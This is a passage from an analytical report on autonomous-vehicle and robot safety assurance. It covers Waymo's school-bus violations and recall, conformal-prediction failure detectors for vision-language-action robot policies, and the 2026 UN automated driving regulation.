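The estimate is only as accurate as P, the model of how people drive. If dangerous cut-ins happened once in 1,000 encounters instead of once in 10,000, the estimate in the example would be ten times too low, however many encounters were simulated. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) worked on this problem by training simulated traffic to reproduce the rates of crashes and near misses in recorded traffic, including at a busy roundabout. But recordings contain few crashes, so the most important part of P is based on the least data. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that this scarcity slows both the training and the evaluation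 of driving systems.

A second assumption is that the simulator contains every situation that matters. A crash that Q never produces adds nothing to the estimate, so a gap in the simulator makes the car look safer. A simulator that only tests how a car reacts to aggressive drivers would have missed the school-bus fault. To find it, a developer would have needed to simulate school buses with working stop arms and count passing a bus with its arm extended as a failure, even without a collision. If the simulator also gives the planning software the positions of other vehicles directly, it does not test the cameras.

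### From the first reports to the recall

US school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign while children get on or off. In Texas, drivers approaching a bus with these signals on must stop and stay stopped. The rule has no exception for a driver who can see that the road is clear, so passing the bus is a good example of a forbidden action.

NHTSA investigates driving software when problems appear, and does not approve it before release. A media report about an incident in Atlanta prompted the agency to open an inquiry into Waymo on 17 October 2025. According to NHTSA, on 22 September a Waymo car with nobody in the driver's seat came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away along the bus's other side past the extended stop arm. Since the fleet was driving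 about two million miles a week, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

Waymo gave its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to notify NHTSA of a defect. Engineers noticed in October that cars were passing school buses more often, found a cause and wrote a correction. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release the correction outside the normal schedule, and the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

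In a letter to Waymo, the Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, listed 19 violations between the start of the school year and 20 November, about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. In one case, a car drove past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

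Those five violations do not prove that the correction failed, because some cars received it only on 17 November. A violation on 1 December is harder to explain, because every car had the new software by then. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports that, according to the district, the bus had already been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute when the car passed it.

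Topka, who heads NHTSA's defect investigations, had already asked Waymo in late November whether it would stop driving at those hours and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The recall didn't change how the cars drove or require the usual workshop visit, because Waymo owns all of its cars and had updated them three weeks before the filing.

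### Why the cars drove on

According to Waymo's recall report, the fault came from a conflict between waiting for a school bus with active signals and getting out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The 20 August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do next. After that, the software sometimes determined that a waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

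The software had included both aims before without causing this behaviour, so the ban stopped working because the developers changed a different component. The ban had evidently been a consideration that another could outweigh, much as rewards can outweigh a penalty in training. The correction prioritises waiting for the bus over clearing the way. A separate runtime filter that held the car still whenever it detected flashing lights or a stop arm would not have depended on the prediction method, although it would still have had to detect them.

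Koopman doubts that this fault explains every case. He writes that many of the videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down, whereas Waymo described cars that were stopping or had stopped and then set off again. The published counts also allow for other causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. By 20 November, Austin had counted 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools had reported six since May, the last on 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Not every violation leads to a citation, so the higher number of violations does not by itself prove that there was another cause. But if any of the Atlanta cases dates from before the August release, that release cannot have caused it.

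A violation in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, published the preliminary facts in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

1. At about 7:55 in the morning, in clear weather, a school bus stopped on a road with two lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out.
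2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, the first vehicle to do so. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and a car behind it followed.

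The software had correctly kept the car stationary, but a remote assistant's wrong answer released it. Changing how the software ranks its aims could not have prevented this. The assistant could have been a second safeguard alongside the car's own detection, but only if both had to agree that the bus was inactive before the car moved. That morning, the assistant's "No" was enough by itself. Waiting for the stop arms to fold in would have taken about a minute.

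The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause or explained why the assistant answered as they did. It is also investigating an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route, and another on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). The NTSB has published no cause for either incident. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote assistants.

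### The recall query

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin district had confirmed 24 violations by mid-January 2026, though some later reports give 23. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's count had risen to nine by the end of that month.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo completed the update, and it wants to know what caused them. NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed. If it does, it could ask for a new or wider recall.

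The agency has kept its total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on a small news blog, but the school districts' figures allow a rough inference. At least 14 of Austin's violations happened before 5 November and six of Atlanta's by 11 November, so at least 20 came before the update was complete. By the end of January, the two districts had reported at most 13 later ones. If NHTSA counted all 20 early cases, it must have counted at least 21 later ones for most to have come after the update. At least eight of those must then have come from other places or later months.

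Waymo told reporters that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Both statements can be true. The correction may have removed the fault it was written for, while other faults kept causing violations until later changes fixed them.

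Koopman argues that Waymo should have stopped driving near school buses much sooner. An operational design domain is supposed to include only conditions that the system handles safely, so once stopped school buses proved to be an exception, he writes, Waymo should have removed them from the domain until it could show that the problem was fixed. It could have avoided bus routes at school times, or treated every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off.

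Waymo refused the district's request to suspend service at those hours, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. One argument for refusing is that the suspension would have covered more than eight hours a day, and if passengers had switched to human drivers who crash more often, it could have caused more injuries than it prevented. That argument does not apply to Koopman's narrower suggestions, which would have required some detours and waiting.

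The company did accept such a restriction for another fault in 2026. Its software could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. According to NHTSA's recall notice 26E035, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it was still developing a remedy. As long as the cars stayed off the affected freeways, they were safe from this fault even without a working fix.

### How many buses it takes

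Under the rule of three, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation to claim with 95% confidence that a repaired car illegally passes a stopped school bus in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. One violation would raise the requirement to about 47,000 encounters, and two would raise it to about 63,000. All of the encounters should involve the same software, or at least versions with no relevant changes.

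CBS News quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying the cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that means 3,000, the fleet needs ten school weeks without illegally passing a bus to supply this evidence. A few days of testing on public roads before a release could not supply it, so developers have to rely on simulations and closed tracks, or release the correction and find out on public roads whether it works.

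Austin's count of violations rose from 19 to 24 in about eight weeks after 20 November. At 3,000 encounters a week nationwide, that is about one violation in 4,800 encounters. At 9,000 a week, it is one in 14,400. The real rate must have been higher, because these figures divide one district's violations by encounters nationwide, and the schools were closed for part of the time. The public record from those weeks therefore does not support a rate below 1 in 10,000.

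The period since March looks better. Roughly 20 school weeks passed between the end of that month and the recall query. At 3,000 encounters a week, that makes 60,000, and no violations in that many encounters would put the rate below 1 in 20,000. However, Waymo's claim is about citations, and a car is cited only if a camera or police officer sees the violation and the authorities follow up. Waymo also hasn't published what it counts as an encounter. Only encounters with active signals should count, because driving past a parked bus with its lights off doesn't test whether the car obeys the rule.

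A count of violations means little unless NHTSA and Waymo define a violation the same way. In its questions to the company, NHTSA counts passing a bus that is about to load or unload, for instance one whose stop arm has just begun to move, and passing one that is just finishing. This is broader than the behaviour in Waymo's recall report, and two people could disagree about when a bus is "about to" load.

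Koopman tries to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations to other vehicles in an area of around 700,000 residents, or about one per 100 people. About 98% of those drivers did not receive a second one. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car and so meets more buses. Only a rate per encounter would allow a fair comparison, and nobody has published one for either group. Waymo says it is confident that its cars do better than people around school buses. That is possible, since five human drivers passed the same bus in the 12 January incident.

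The 98% figure is more informative. A fine usually changes the behaviour of the driver who gets it, but not that of other drivers. In a fleet, every car has the same fault, and Waymo reported the defect in 100% of its 3,067 vehicles. A working correction reaches all of them within two weeks, which is an advantage over fining people one at a time, but if the correction is incomplete, the whole fleet remains at fault.

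### Fewer injuries and a broken rule

Waymo's low injury rate is consistent with the violations because the rate is averaged over all of the fleet's driving, and encounters with school buses are a tiny part of that. Suppose each of 3,000 weekly encounters covers 100 metres of road. Together they would account for about 190 of the two million miles the fleet was driving each week in late 2025, or about one mile in 10,000. Even if the cars behaved badly in every encounter, the fleet's average injury rate could still be low.

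Most violations also end without harm. If a hundred cars pass a school bus illegally and each pass has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously injuring a child, the expected number of serious injuries is 0.1. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, and no analysis of crash rates could detect a difference of 0.1 next to that. The fault would show up in the comparison only after it had injured several children, and the rule is meant to prevent the first injury. In its recall, Waymo reports no collisions from the behaviour, but with so few passes we would expect none whether the risk of each was one in a thousand or one in a million. By the rule of three, even a hundred passes without a collision would only show that the risk of each is below 3%.

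A crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 shows the strength of these cars and the limits of comparing them with people. A child ran into the street from behind a double-parked vehicle near an elementary school, and a Waymo car hit the child, causing minor injuries. NTSB confirms that the car had been travelling at 17 miles per hour. Blad cites Waymo's statement that the car braked to under 6 miles per hour before contact, and that Waymo's model estimates a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. A car at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14.

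If the model is right, the car's quick reaction spared the child a much worse injury. But the comparison starts when the child appeared and assumes the human driver was going the same speed as the car. A careful driver might already have slowed down, because it was drop-off time within two blocks of the school, and there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area (NHTSA, 2026). The agency is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at such times, before an emergency begins.

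Koopman proposes that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation, not just on average. Applied literally, this standard could keep a fleet off the road because of one weakness, even if the fleet would prevent hundreds of injuries elsewhere. It could also never be fully tested, because there are unlimited situations and each would need thousands of trials. The standard is practical for a short list of clear prohibitions, such as those against passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed road. A regulator can require a developer to count those encounters separately, publish the violations, and keep its cars out of such situations until the count is large enough.

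## General-purpose robot policies: statistical bounds from limited trials

Developers of general-purpose robots have much less evidence than Waymo, whose cars have a long record of doing one job. A general-purpose robot may have to do hundreds of tasks, and a laboratory may run each only a few dozen times. Researchers cannot yet prove how these robots will behave, so they use statistics to decide when a robot should stop or ask for help. The resulting guarantees typically allow error rates of several percent, and they can fail when the robot gets a task or a room that the trials did not include.

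### How a vision-language-action model moves a robot

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "pick up the lid and place it on the pot". It outputs a short series of movements. The robot carries out the first few, takes new images and runs the network again. Developers start with a network already trained to connect images with text, add a part that outputs movements, and train the result on recorded demonstrations of many tasks. Some models, such as OpenVLA, select each movement from a fixed list of values, much as a chatbot generates words. Others, such as π0, start from random numbers and refine them into a smooth motion.

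A vision-language-action (VLA) model can attempt instructions that no demonstration covered, but it often fails. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) puts success rates at up to 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on new ones.

Verifiers can't handle these models, in part because the models have billions of weights and take large inputs. A single camera image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers.

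Better verifiers might reduce both problems, but they would still need a property to prove, and nobody has a formula for "do not harm". In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) tried a modest substitute in a simulator, counting an action as unsafe if the contact force exceeded 50 newtons. This made 45% of the robot's actions unsafe, but also 92% of the expert demonstrations of handling butter. They then set a separate limit for each task, slightly above the forces in the expert demonstrations, and the unsafe share fell to 8.6%. The limit for butter became 260 newtons, roughly the weight of 26 kilograms. The new rule only keeps the robot from pressing much harder than an expert did, so it would also allow 260 newtons on a finger that got in the way of the butter.

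### From calibration episodes to an alarm

A developer who can't prove anything about the model can still have a second program watch it and raise an alarm when an episode seems likely to fail. Suppose this program outputs a score that rises as things get worse. Conformal prediction, which Kwon and colleagues used to set the safety margin of their filter, determines how high the score may go before the alarm sounds. Its most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

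1. Train the scoring program on one set of episodes, then leave it unchanged.
2. Collect n other episodes in which the robot succeeded, and note the highest score in each.
3. Choose a tolerable rate of false alarms, α. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and use number k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. In a new episode, raise the alarm if the score exceeds the threshold.

With 50 episodes and α = 10%, 51 × 0.9 is 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th-lowest score. If the next successful episode comes from the same source as the first 50, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 possible ranks. The episode triggers a false alarm only if that score ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%. This argument requires no assumptions about the network, so it also holds for networks with billions of weights.

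The 9.8% false-alarm rate is an average over every calibration set the team might have collected, but the team has only one. About one in nine sets of 50 episodes will produce a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 15%. The figure is also an average over all the places and people in the episodes. A 10% error rate could mean no errors in nine kitchens and an error every time in the tenth, so the average doesn't limit the error rate in any one kitchen.

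### What fifty episodes can support

The method can't set a threshold above the highest score recorded, so α can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). With 50 episodes, that is 1/51, or about 2%. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would require 9,999 successful episodes, and an update to the policy could make them all obsolete. At three minutes each, including resetting the table, they would take about 500 hours, or 1,000 hours if the robot succeeded only half the time.

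Counting successes directly has a similar limit. If a robot succeeds in all of 50 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 5.8% (the rule of three gives 6%), or about one failure in every 17 episodes.

### False alarms and missed failures

A threshold calibrated on successful episodes limits only false alarms. A detector that produced random scores would meet a 10% limit on false alarms but catch only 10% of the failures. To limit missed failures, developers have to calibrate on failed episodes, which are harder to collect when the robot rarely fails or its failures are expensive.

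Gu and colleagues' detector has a bound on false alarms over a whole episode. At each step, a small network computes the score from the values in the VLA's last layer, just before the VLA turns them into movements. They trained this network on successful and failed episodes, labeled only by how each one ended. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step. Its threshold varies during the episode.

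"Failure" here means that the robot did not complete its task, even if it only froze and did no harm. A robot that knocks over a glass on the way to placing the lid counts as a success.

Gu and colleagues tested the detector on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO-10 and SimplerEnv, and on a real Franka arm. The arm performed 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a knife on a plate, with 30 successful and 30 failed episodes of each. In every test they kept some tasks out of training and calibration. The table shows how often the simpler of their two detectors scored a randomly chosen failed episode higher than a randomly chosen successful one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

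| Policy | Test | Familiar tasks | New tasks | False alarms on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-10 | 73% | 73% | Close to the set level |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO-10 | 90% | 80% | Above it |
| π0 | LIBERO-10 | 74% | 73% | Above it |
| π0, reimplemented | SimplerEnv | 90% | 85% | Close to the set level |
| π0-FAST | Real arm | 87% | 64% | Above it |

The false-alarm limit failed in three of the five settings because the calibration episodes came from familiar tasks and the new episodes did not, which breaks the assumption behind the rank argument. Gu and colleagues plot detection rates over many values of α rather than reporting a single number. As a rough estimate, if the scores of successful and failed episodes follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that ranks 64% of pairs correctly catches only about 22% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Under the same conditions,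 one that ranks 78% correctly, the average for new tasks in simulation, catches about 42%.

To measure the lead time, Gu and colleagues had people watch videos of the failed episodes and mark when they would have stepped in. With α at 15%, the detector often raised the alarm before that point. For π0-FAST in simulation, it flagged 40% of the failures right after the first time step. The robot can hardly have made a mistake by then, so the detector was probably responding to a difficult task or starting position. The comparison also somewhat favours the detector, because when the moment of failure was unclear, people marked a point a few seconds after the robot got stuck or after several missed grasps.

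### Confidence signals that measure the wrong thing

Some systems improve a VLA's results by generating several candidate actions and carrying out the one a second program rates highest. This doesn't help if all the candidates are bad, so Singh and colleagues let the robot reject them all.

In the main experiments, the system made eight candidate actions by adding random noise to the model's proposed action. These candidates already provide two possible warning signals, the model's confidence in the chosen candidate and the disagreement between the candidates. Neither helped predict unsafe actions. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, their correlations with unsafe actions had strengths of 0.05 and 0.01. Their correlations with the amount of added noise were both 0.98. Eight noisy copies of one movement differ by roughly the size of the noise, whether or not the model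 has interpreted the scene correctly.

The two signals did better when the candidates came from the model's own randomness, with strengths of 0.25 and 0.20. Singh and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict unsafe actions from the images, the task and the proposed action, and it reached about 0.4 with either method. A trained detector also did better in Gu and colleagues' simulations. On new tasks, it ranked 78% of pairs correctly, compared with 62% to 71% for disagreement between ten samples and 54% to 62% for the probabilities that the models assigned to their own outputs. A developer should therefore test even a plausible confidence signal against recorded failures before using it.

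Singh and colleagues aim to guarantee a limit on missed failures, meaning unsafe actions that the robot carries out. With their trained network and a limit of 5%, the simulated robot carried out 78% of the proposed actions, and typically 2.7% of those were unsafe. The unsafe share stayed within the limit in 86% of the random splits of the data into training, calibration and test sets.

Singh and colleagues state the limit as a share of the actions carried out, but their proof supports only a weaker claim, because the formula for the threshold limits unsafe actions as a share of all decisions, including those where the robot does nothing. If a cautious robot acted on only one decision in ten, half of its actions could be unsafe and still make up only 5% of all decisions. When the robot acts on 78% of decisions, the gap is small, since 5% of all decisions is 6.4% of the actions carried out.

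A single threshold can also meet the limit overall while failing on one task. In a larger experiment, the limit held for handling ketchup in only 71% of the divisions. When Singh and colleagues set a separate threshold for each task, the limit held in at least 93% of the divisions for every task. At a 5% limit, separate thresholds require at least 19 calibration decisions per task.

### New surroundings

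When Singh and colleagues left the ketchup task out of training, typically 9.4% of the actions carried out on it were unsafe, nearly twice the limit. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare a failure detector for such differences between training and use. They reran the robot with distracting objects in the scene, a changed background or a reworded instruction, and added these episodes to the data used to train and calibrate a detector like that of Gu and colleagues. The new detector separated failures from successes better than the original in all four settings, two simulated and two real.

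The new detector was still not good enough to rely on. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught. For π0 on a real arm, the original detector scored 0.41 and the new one 0.54, but a detector that raised an alarm in every episode would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the episodes failed. For π0-FAST, the new detector scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for constant alarms.

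The bound is again on false alarms. For π0 on the real arm, Rajaprakash and colleagues had at most 23 successful episodes for calibration, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 4%. Their method helps with changes in the surroundings that someone anticipated, but they acknowledge that it does not restore the formal guarantee for arbitrary changes.

### Correlated steps and human help

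Fifty half-minute episodes, recorded at ten images a second, contain 15,000 images but only 50 independent calibration examples, because successive images are almost identical.

One valid approach is to calibrate each time step separately and add up the error rates. For a total of 5% over 100 steps, each step may then contribute only 0.05%, which takes 1,999 episodes. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, point out that adding up the steps can make the bounds far too cautious. They instead use one score for the whole episode,

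s = max(w₁s₁, w₂s₂, …, w_T s_T)

where s₁ to s_T are the errors at each step. The weights, chosen with separate data, can keep steps with naturally large errors from dominating the maximum.

Human help can also make the calibration invalid. Until the first alarm, an episode unfolds exactly as it would have without the detector, so the calibration still applies. If a person then moves the arm and hands control back, the robot is in a situation unlike any in calibration episodes without help. Changing the detector's threshold also changes when help arrives, and therefore everything the robot sees afterwards.

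Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, deal with this by running complete calibration episodes for every threshold, including any help the robot receives. Their robot looks up similar demonstrations while it works, and a small network estimates how far the proposed action is from what an expert would do. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, an expert (in the experiments, another trained policy) chooses the action. For each threshold, they count the failed episodes and calculate the probability of so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit. They accept the threshold only if that probability is very small.

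Testing more thresholds requires a stricter standard for each, because one of them may pass by luck. Suppose the limit is a 20% failure rate and a team runs 50 calibration episodes per threshold. If the team tests a single threshold, it can accept it with 95% confidence only if there are at most five failures. If it tests ten and wants the same overall confidence, it can accept only thresholds with at most two failures.

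This procedure limits how often the robot and the expert fail together. It does not separately limit false alarms or missed failures, and a robot that asked for help at every step would pass if the expert was good enough. In simulation, Liu and colleagues reached their target in 11 of 12 settings. With π0-FAST, average success rose from 63% to 72%, with expert help in 49% of the steps. Asking equally often at random moments gave 65.5%, so the timing of the requests mattered. When the signal was based on the spread of the model's action probabilities, the robot asked for help in 59% of the steps and the success rate was 70%.

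The target success rates were low, at 35% to 80%, so the guarantee allowed failure rates of 20% to 65%. Liu and colleagues also add the expert's corrections to the robot's stored demonstrations. This changes the robot's behaviour, so they recalibrate with fresh episodes after every update.

### Conformal bounds on the motion itself

Conformal prediction can also support a proof about where a machine will go. Wu and colleagues proved that their controllers stay safe for a limited number of steps, but they treated a learned model of the motion as exact. Ma and colleagues allow for the model's errors:

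1. They train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. They compare its predictions with recorded motion and use conformal prediction to put an interval around each prediction.
3. They compute all the states the machine could reach if every error stayed inside its interval, and check that none of them is unsafe during the next K steps.
4. They add a statistical bound for the starting states, since they have only a sample of those.

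The result is a lower limit on the probability that the machine stays safe for all K steps. Ma and colleagues also train the policy and the motion model together, so that the intervals stay small where safety depends on them. They tested the method in seven simulated settings, including pole balancing, lane keeping and drone flight. They report high rewards and stronger provable guarantees than other safe reinforcement learning methods achieved.

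This removes a major weakness of the earlier proofs, but it works with states described by a few numbers, such as position and speed. To apply it to a VLA, someone would need to predict camera images with tight error bounds, propagate those bounds through billions of weights, and define which states are unsafe.

### Limiting the commands instead

A safety layer can avoid these difficulties by restricting only the robot's movements. Thumm and Althoff's braking filter would work with a VLA because its proof assumes nothing about the policy. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) lists several safety layers designed for learned robot policies. One, VLSA, needs a model of the robot's motion and corrects each action with a control barrier function, as some car filters do.

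Gupta tested a simpler layer that needs no such model. It cuts off any command outside position and speed limits that Gupta derived from demonstrations. The tests used three simulated policies with 38 to 262 million weights, much smaller than the VLAs in the other experiments. With the layer, success fell from 58% to 57% for the first policy, from 56.5% to 54.5% for the second and from 62% to 56% for the third. Gupta describes this as no significant loss. But the third policy's results come from 50 episodes with the layer and 50 without it, so they are also compatible with a loss of 25 percentage points.

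Exceeding the speed limit was a poor sign of failure. Ranking pairs by the number of violations was correct for 41%, 52% and 69% of pairs for the three policies. Ranking them by how often a command changed direction was correct for 79% to 93%, because a failing policy often moves back and forth without making progress. Gupta concludes that some policies fail mainly through wrong actions that look physically normal. A speed limit can stop an arm from swinging dangerously fast, but not from slowly and smoothly putting a knife within a child's reach.

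## The United Nations driving regulation of 2026: a safety case instead of a proof

Regulators have to decide whether to allow a self-driving car before anyone has proved what it will do and before it has driven enough miles to show how often it fails. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules for this decision. Under these rules, the manufacturer has to write a safety case and keep checking it once the car is on the road. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough for its intended use. The rules require neither a proof nor a maximum failure rate.

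### Two treaties with different legal effects

The forum adopted the same rules in two votes because its members belong to two overlapping treaties. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the results as UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement. Both apply to vehicles that take over the whole driving task, not to driver-assistance systems.

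| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Unanimous, with more than half of the 62 parties taking part | 13 countries in favour, including the US, Canada and China |
| Effect | Approval in one country opens the markets of the others | Each country decides what to put into its own law |
| Start | Probably January 2027 | Whenever national law adopts it |

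The details of the votes come from *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. The January date comes from the secretary of the drafting group, in the same report. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, from UN News, instead said the rules would enter into force in about a month. January fits better with the 1958 agreement, which gives countries six months to object to a new regulation.

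The US, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 agreement. Under the 1998 agreement, a country should start a process to adopt some or all of the rules, or explain in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The law firm Sidley writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

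China moved faster. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that a Chinese ministry announced national standards that build on the global rules but go into more detail. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. It applies to new models from July 2027 and to all models from July 2028.

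AFP cites an estimate of 8,000 robotaxis in the US and China at the end of 2025. The UN rules don't directly bind Waymo's fleet in the US or its Chinese competitors' fleets in China, but they may influence what national regulators ask for.

### What a manufacturer has to show

Some of the duties apply to the company rather than the car. The manufacturer must run a safety management system from development until after the cars are in use. This system is a set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling changes and learning from incidents. Sidley notes that it must undergo periodic independent audits, both internal and external. An auditor could ask, for example, who decides which tests to repeat after a software update.

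In the safety case for the driving system, the manufacturer first has to describe the operational design domain, which is the places, road types, speeds, weather, lighting and traffic it designed the system for. It then has to identify the hazards within that domain and argue that the system deals with them.

Suppose a company wants to run a shuttle at up to 50 km/h and claims that it stops for pedestrians on crossings. If the shuttle takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s², it needs about 26 metres to stop. The company could then support its claim with three smaller ones, each with its own evidence:

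- The sensors detect a pedestrian at 40 metres, even in heavy rain.
- The software starts braking within half a second of the detection.
- The brakes achieve 5 m/s² on a wet road with a full load.

An assessor can challenge each claim separately. If the sensors reach only 20 metres in fog, the company has to improve them, lower the speed or exclude fog from the operating domain. A proof about a runtime filter could support the second claim, but the rules are neutral about technology and don't require one.

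The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. For simulation, manufacturers must also document the scope and limits of each set of tools, under an amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The authority can run its own confirmatory tests. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would allow these tests inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it, and in simulation as well as on a track.

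After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the fleet. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, describes three levels of reporting: prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on trends. The vehicles must also store data for investigators, including images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after a recorded event.

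### What counts as an unreasonable risk

The rules set two general standards. The system must be "free from unreasonable safety risks" and must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver".

The word "unreasonable" implies that some risk will remain. The safety case must show that this remaining risk is acceptable, but the rules set no numerical limit for it. ISO 26262, an established standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral views. People therefore have to judge whether a risk is unreasonable, and they may disagree.

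SAE International, an association of automotive engineers, proposed guidance on how to judge faults that appear after approval. A fault would count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that the risk was unreasonable within the declared domain. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an earlier proposal would also have deleted references to reduced safety margins and to limits on overall exposure to hazards. Both changes would give manufacturers more room to argue that a known fault is tolerable.

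US law uses the same phrase in its definition of vehicle safety. But as Consumer Reports explains, NHTSA mostly decides what is unreasonable through its powers over defects and non-compliance, once the vehicles are in use. The UN rules require the manufacturer to make the argument beforehand.

The comparison with a human driver is demanding in that it excludes the drunk and tired drivers who are part of Waymo's benchmark. But the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and developers of self-driving vehicles, objects that the draft defined neither the baseline nor a way to demonstrate equivalence. So it is unclear whether a car that drives better than a careful person on most roads is allowed to drive worse near a school. Koopman's standard for robotaxis would not allow this, because it applies to every specific situation.

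### Duties that come close to "never"

Several of the regulation's duties are worded like bans. Sidley and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation quote the duties on collisions, road rules and behaviour after a crash from the early 2026 draft, and the June amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs did not change them. The entries on stopping are based partly on proposed guidance.

| Situation | Duty | Absolute or qualified |
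|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision" | Absolute, but someone has to establish the cause |
| Traffic rules | "Shall comply with traffic rules" | Absolute, but tied to how the local law applies |
| Unavoidable collision | "Shall aim to mitigate its severity" | Qualified: a duty to try |
| After a collision | Remain stationary | One exception: a road safety agent directs otherwise |
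| Leaving the operational design domain | Aim to stop in a safe place, in line with traffic rules | Qualified: a duty to try |
| Failure that requires a stop | Reach a "mitigated risk condition" | The stop is required, the method and final position are open |
| Traffic flow | No unreasonable disruption | Qualified by "unreasonable" |

The ban on causing collisions resembles Mobileye's promise never to cause a crash, but the UN rules contain no formula like RSS for deciding who caused one. Under guidance proposed by SAE, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause of any collision during approval testing. If the driving system had contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the causes. Collisions after approval would be handled through the monitoring process, with national law taken into account. So a single crash would not automatically lead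 to approval being refused or withdrawn.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers the ban unachievable because sensors can become obscured, other people behave unpredictably and cars need distance to stop. The point about other people is weak, since a car that someone else hits without warning has not caused the crash. Obscured sensors are a better argument, because if mud on a camera hides a cyclist and the car turns into them, the car's driving has caused the collision even if the company took every reasonable precaution. The trade group would rather judge such cases by whether the risk was unreasonable.

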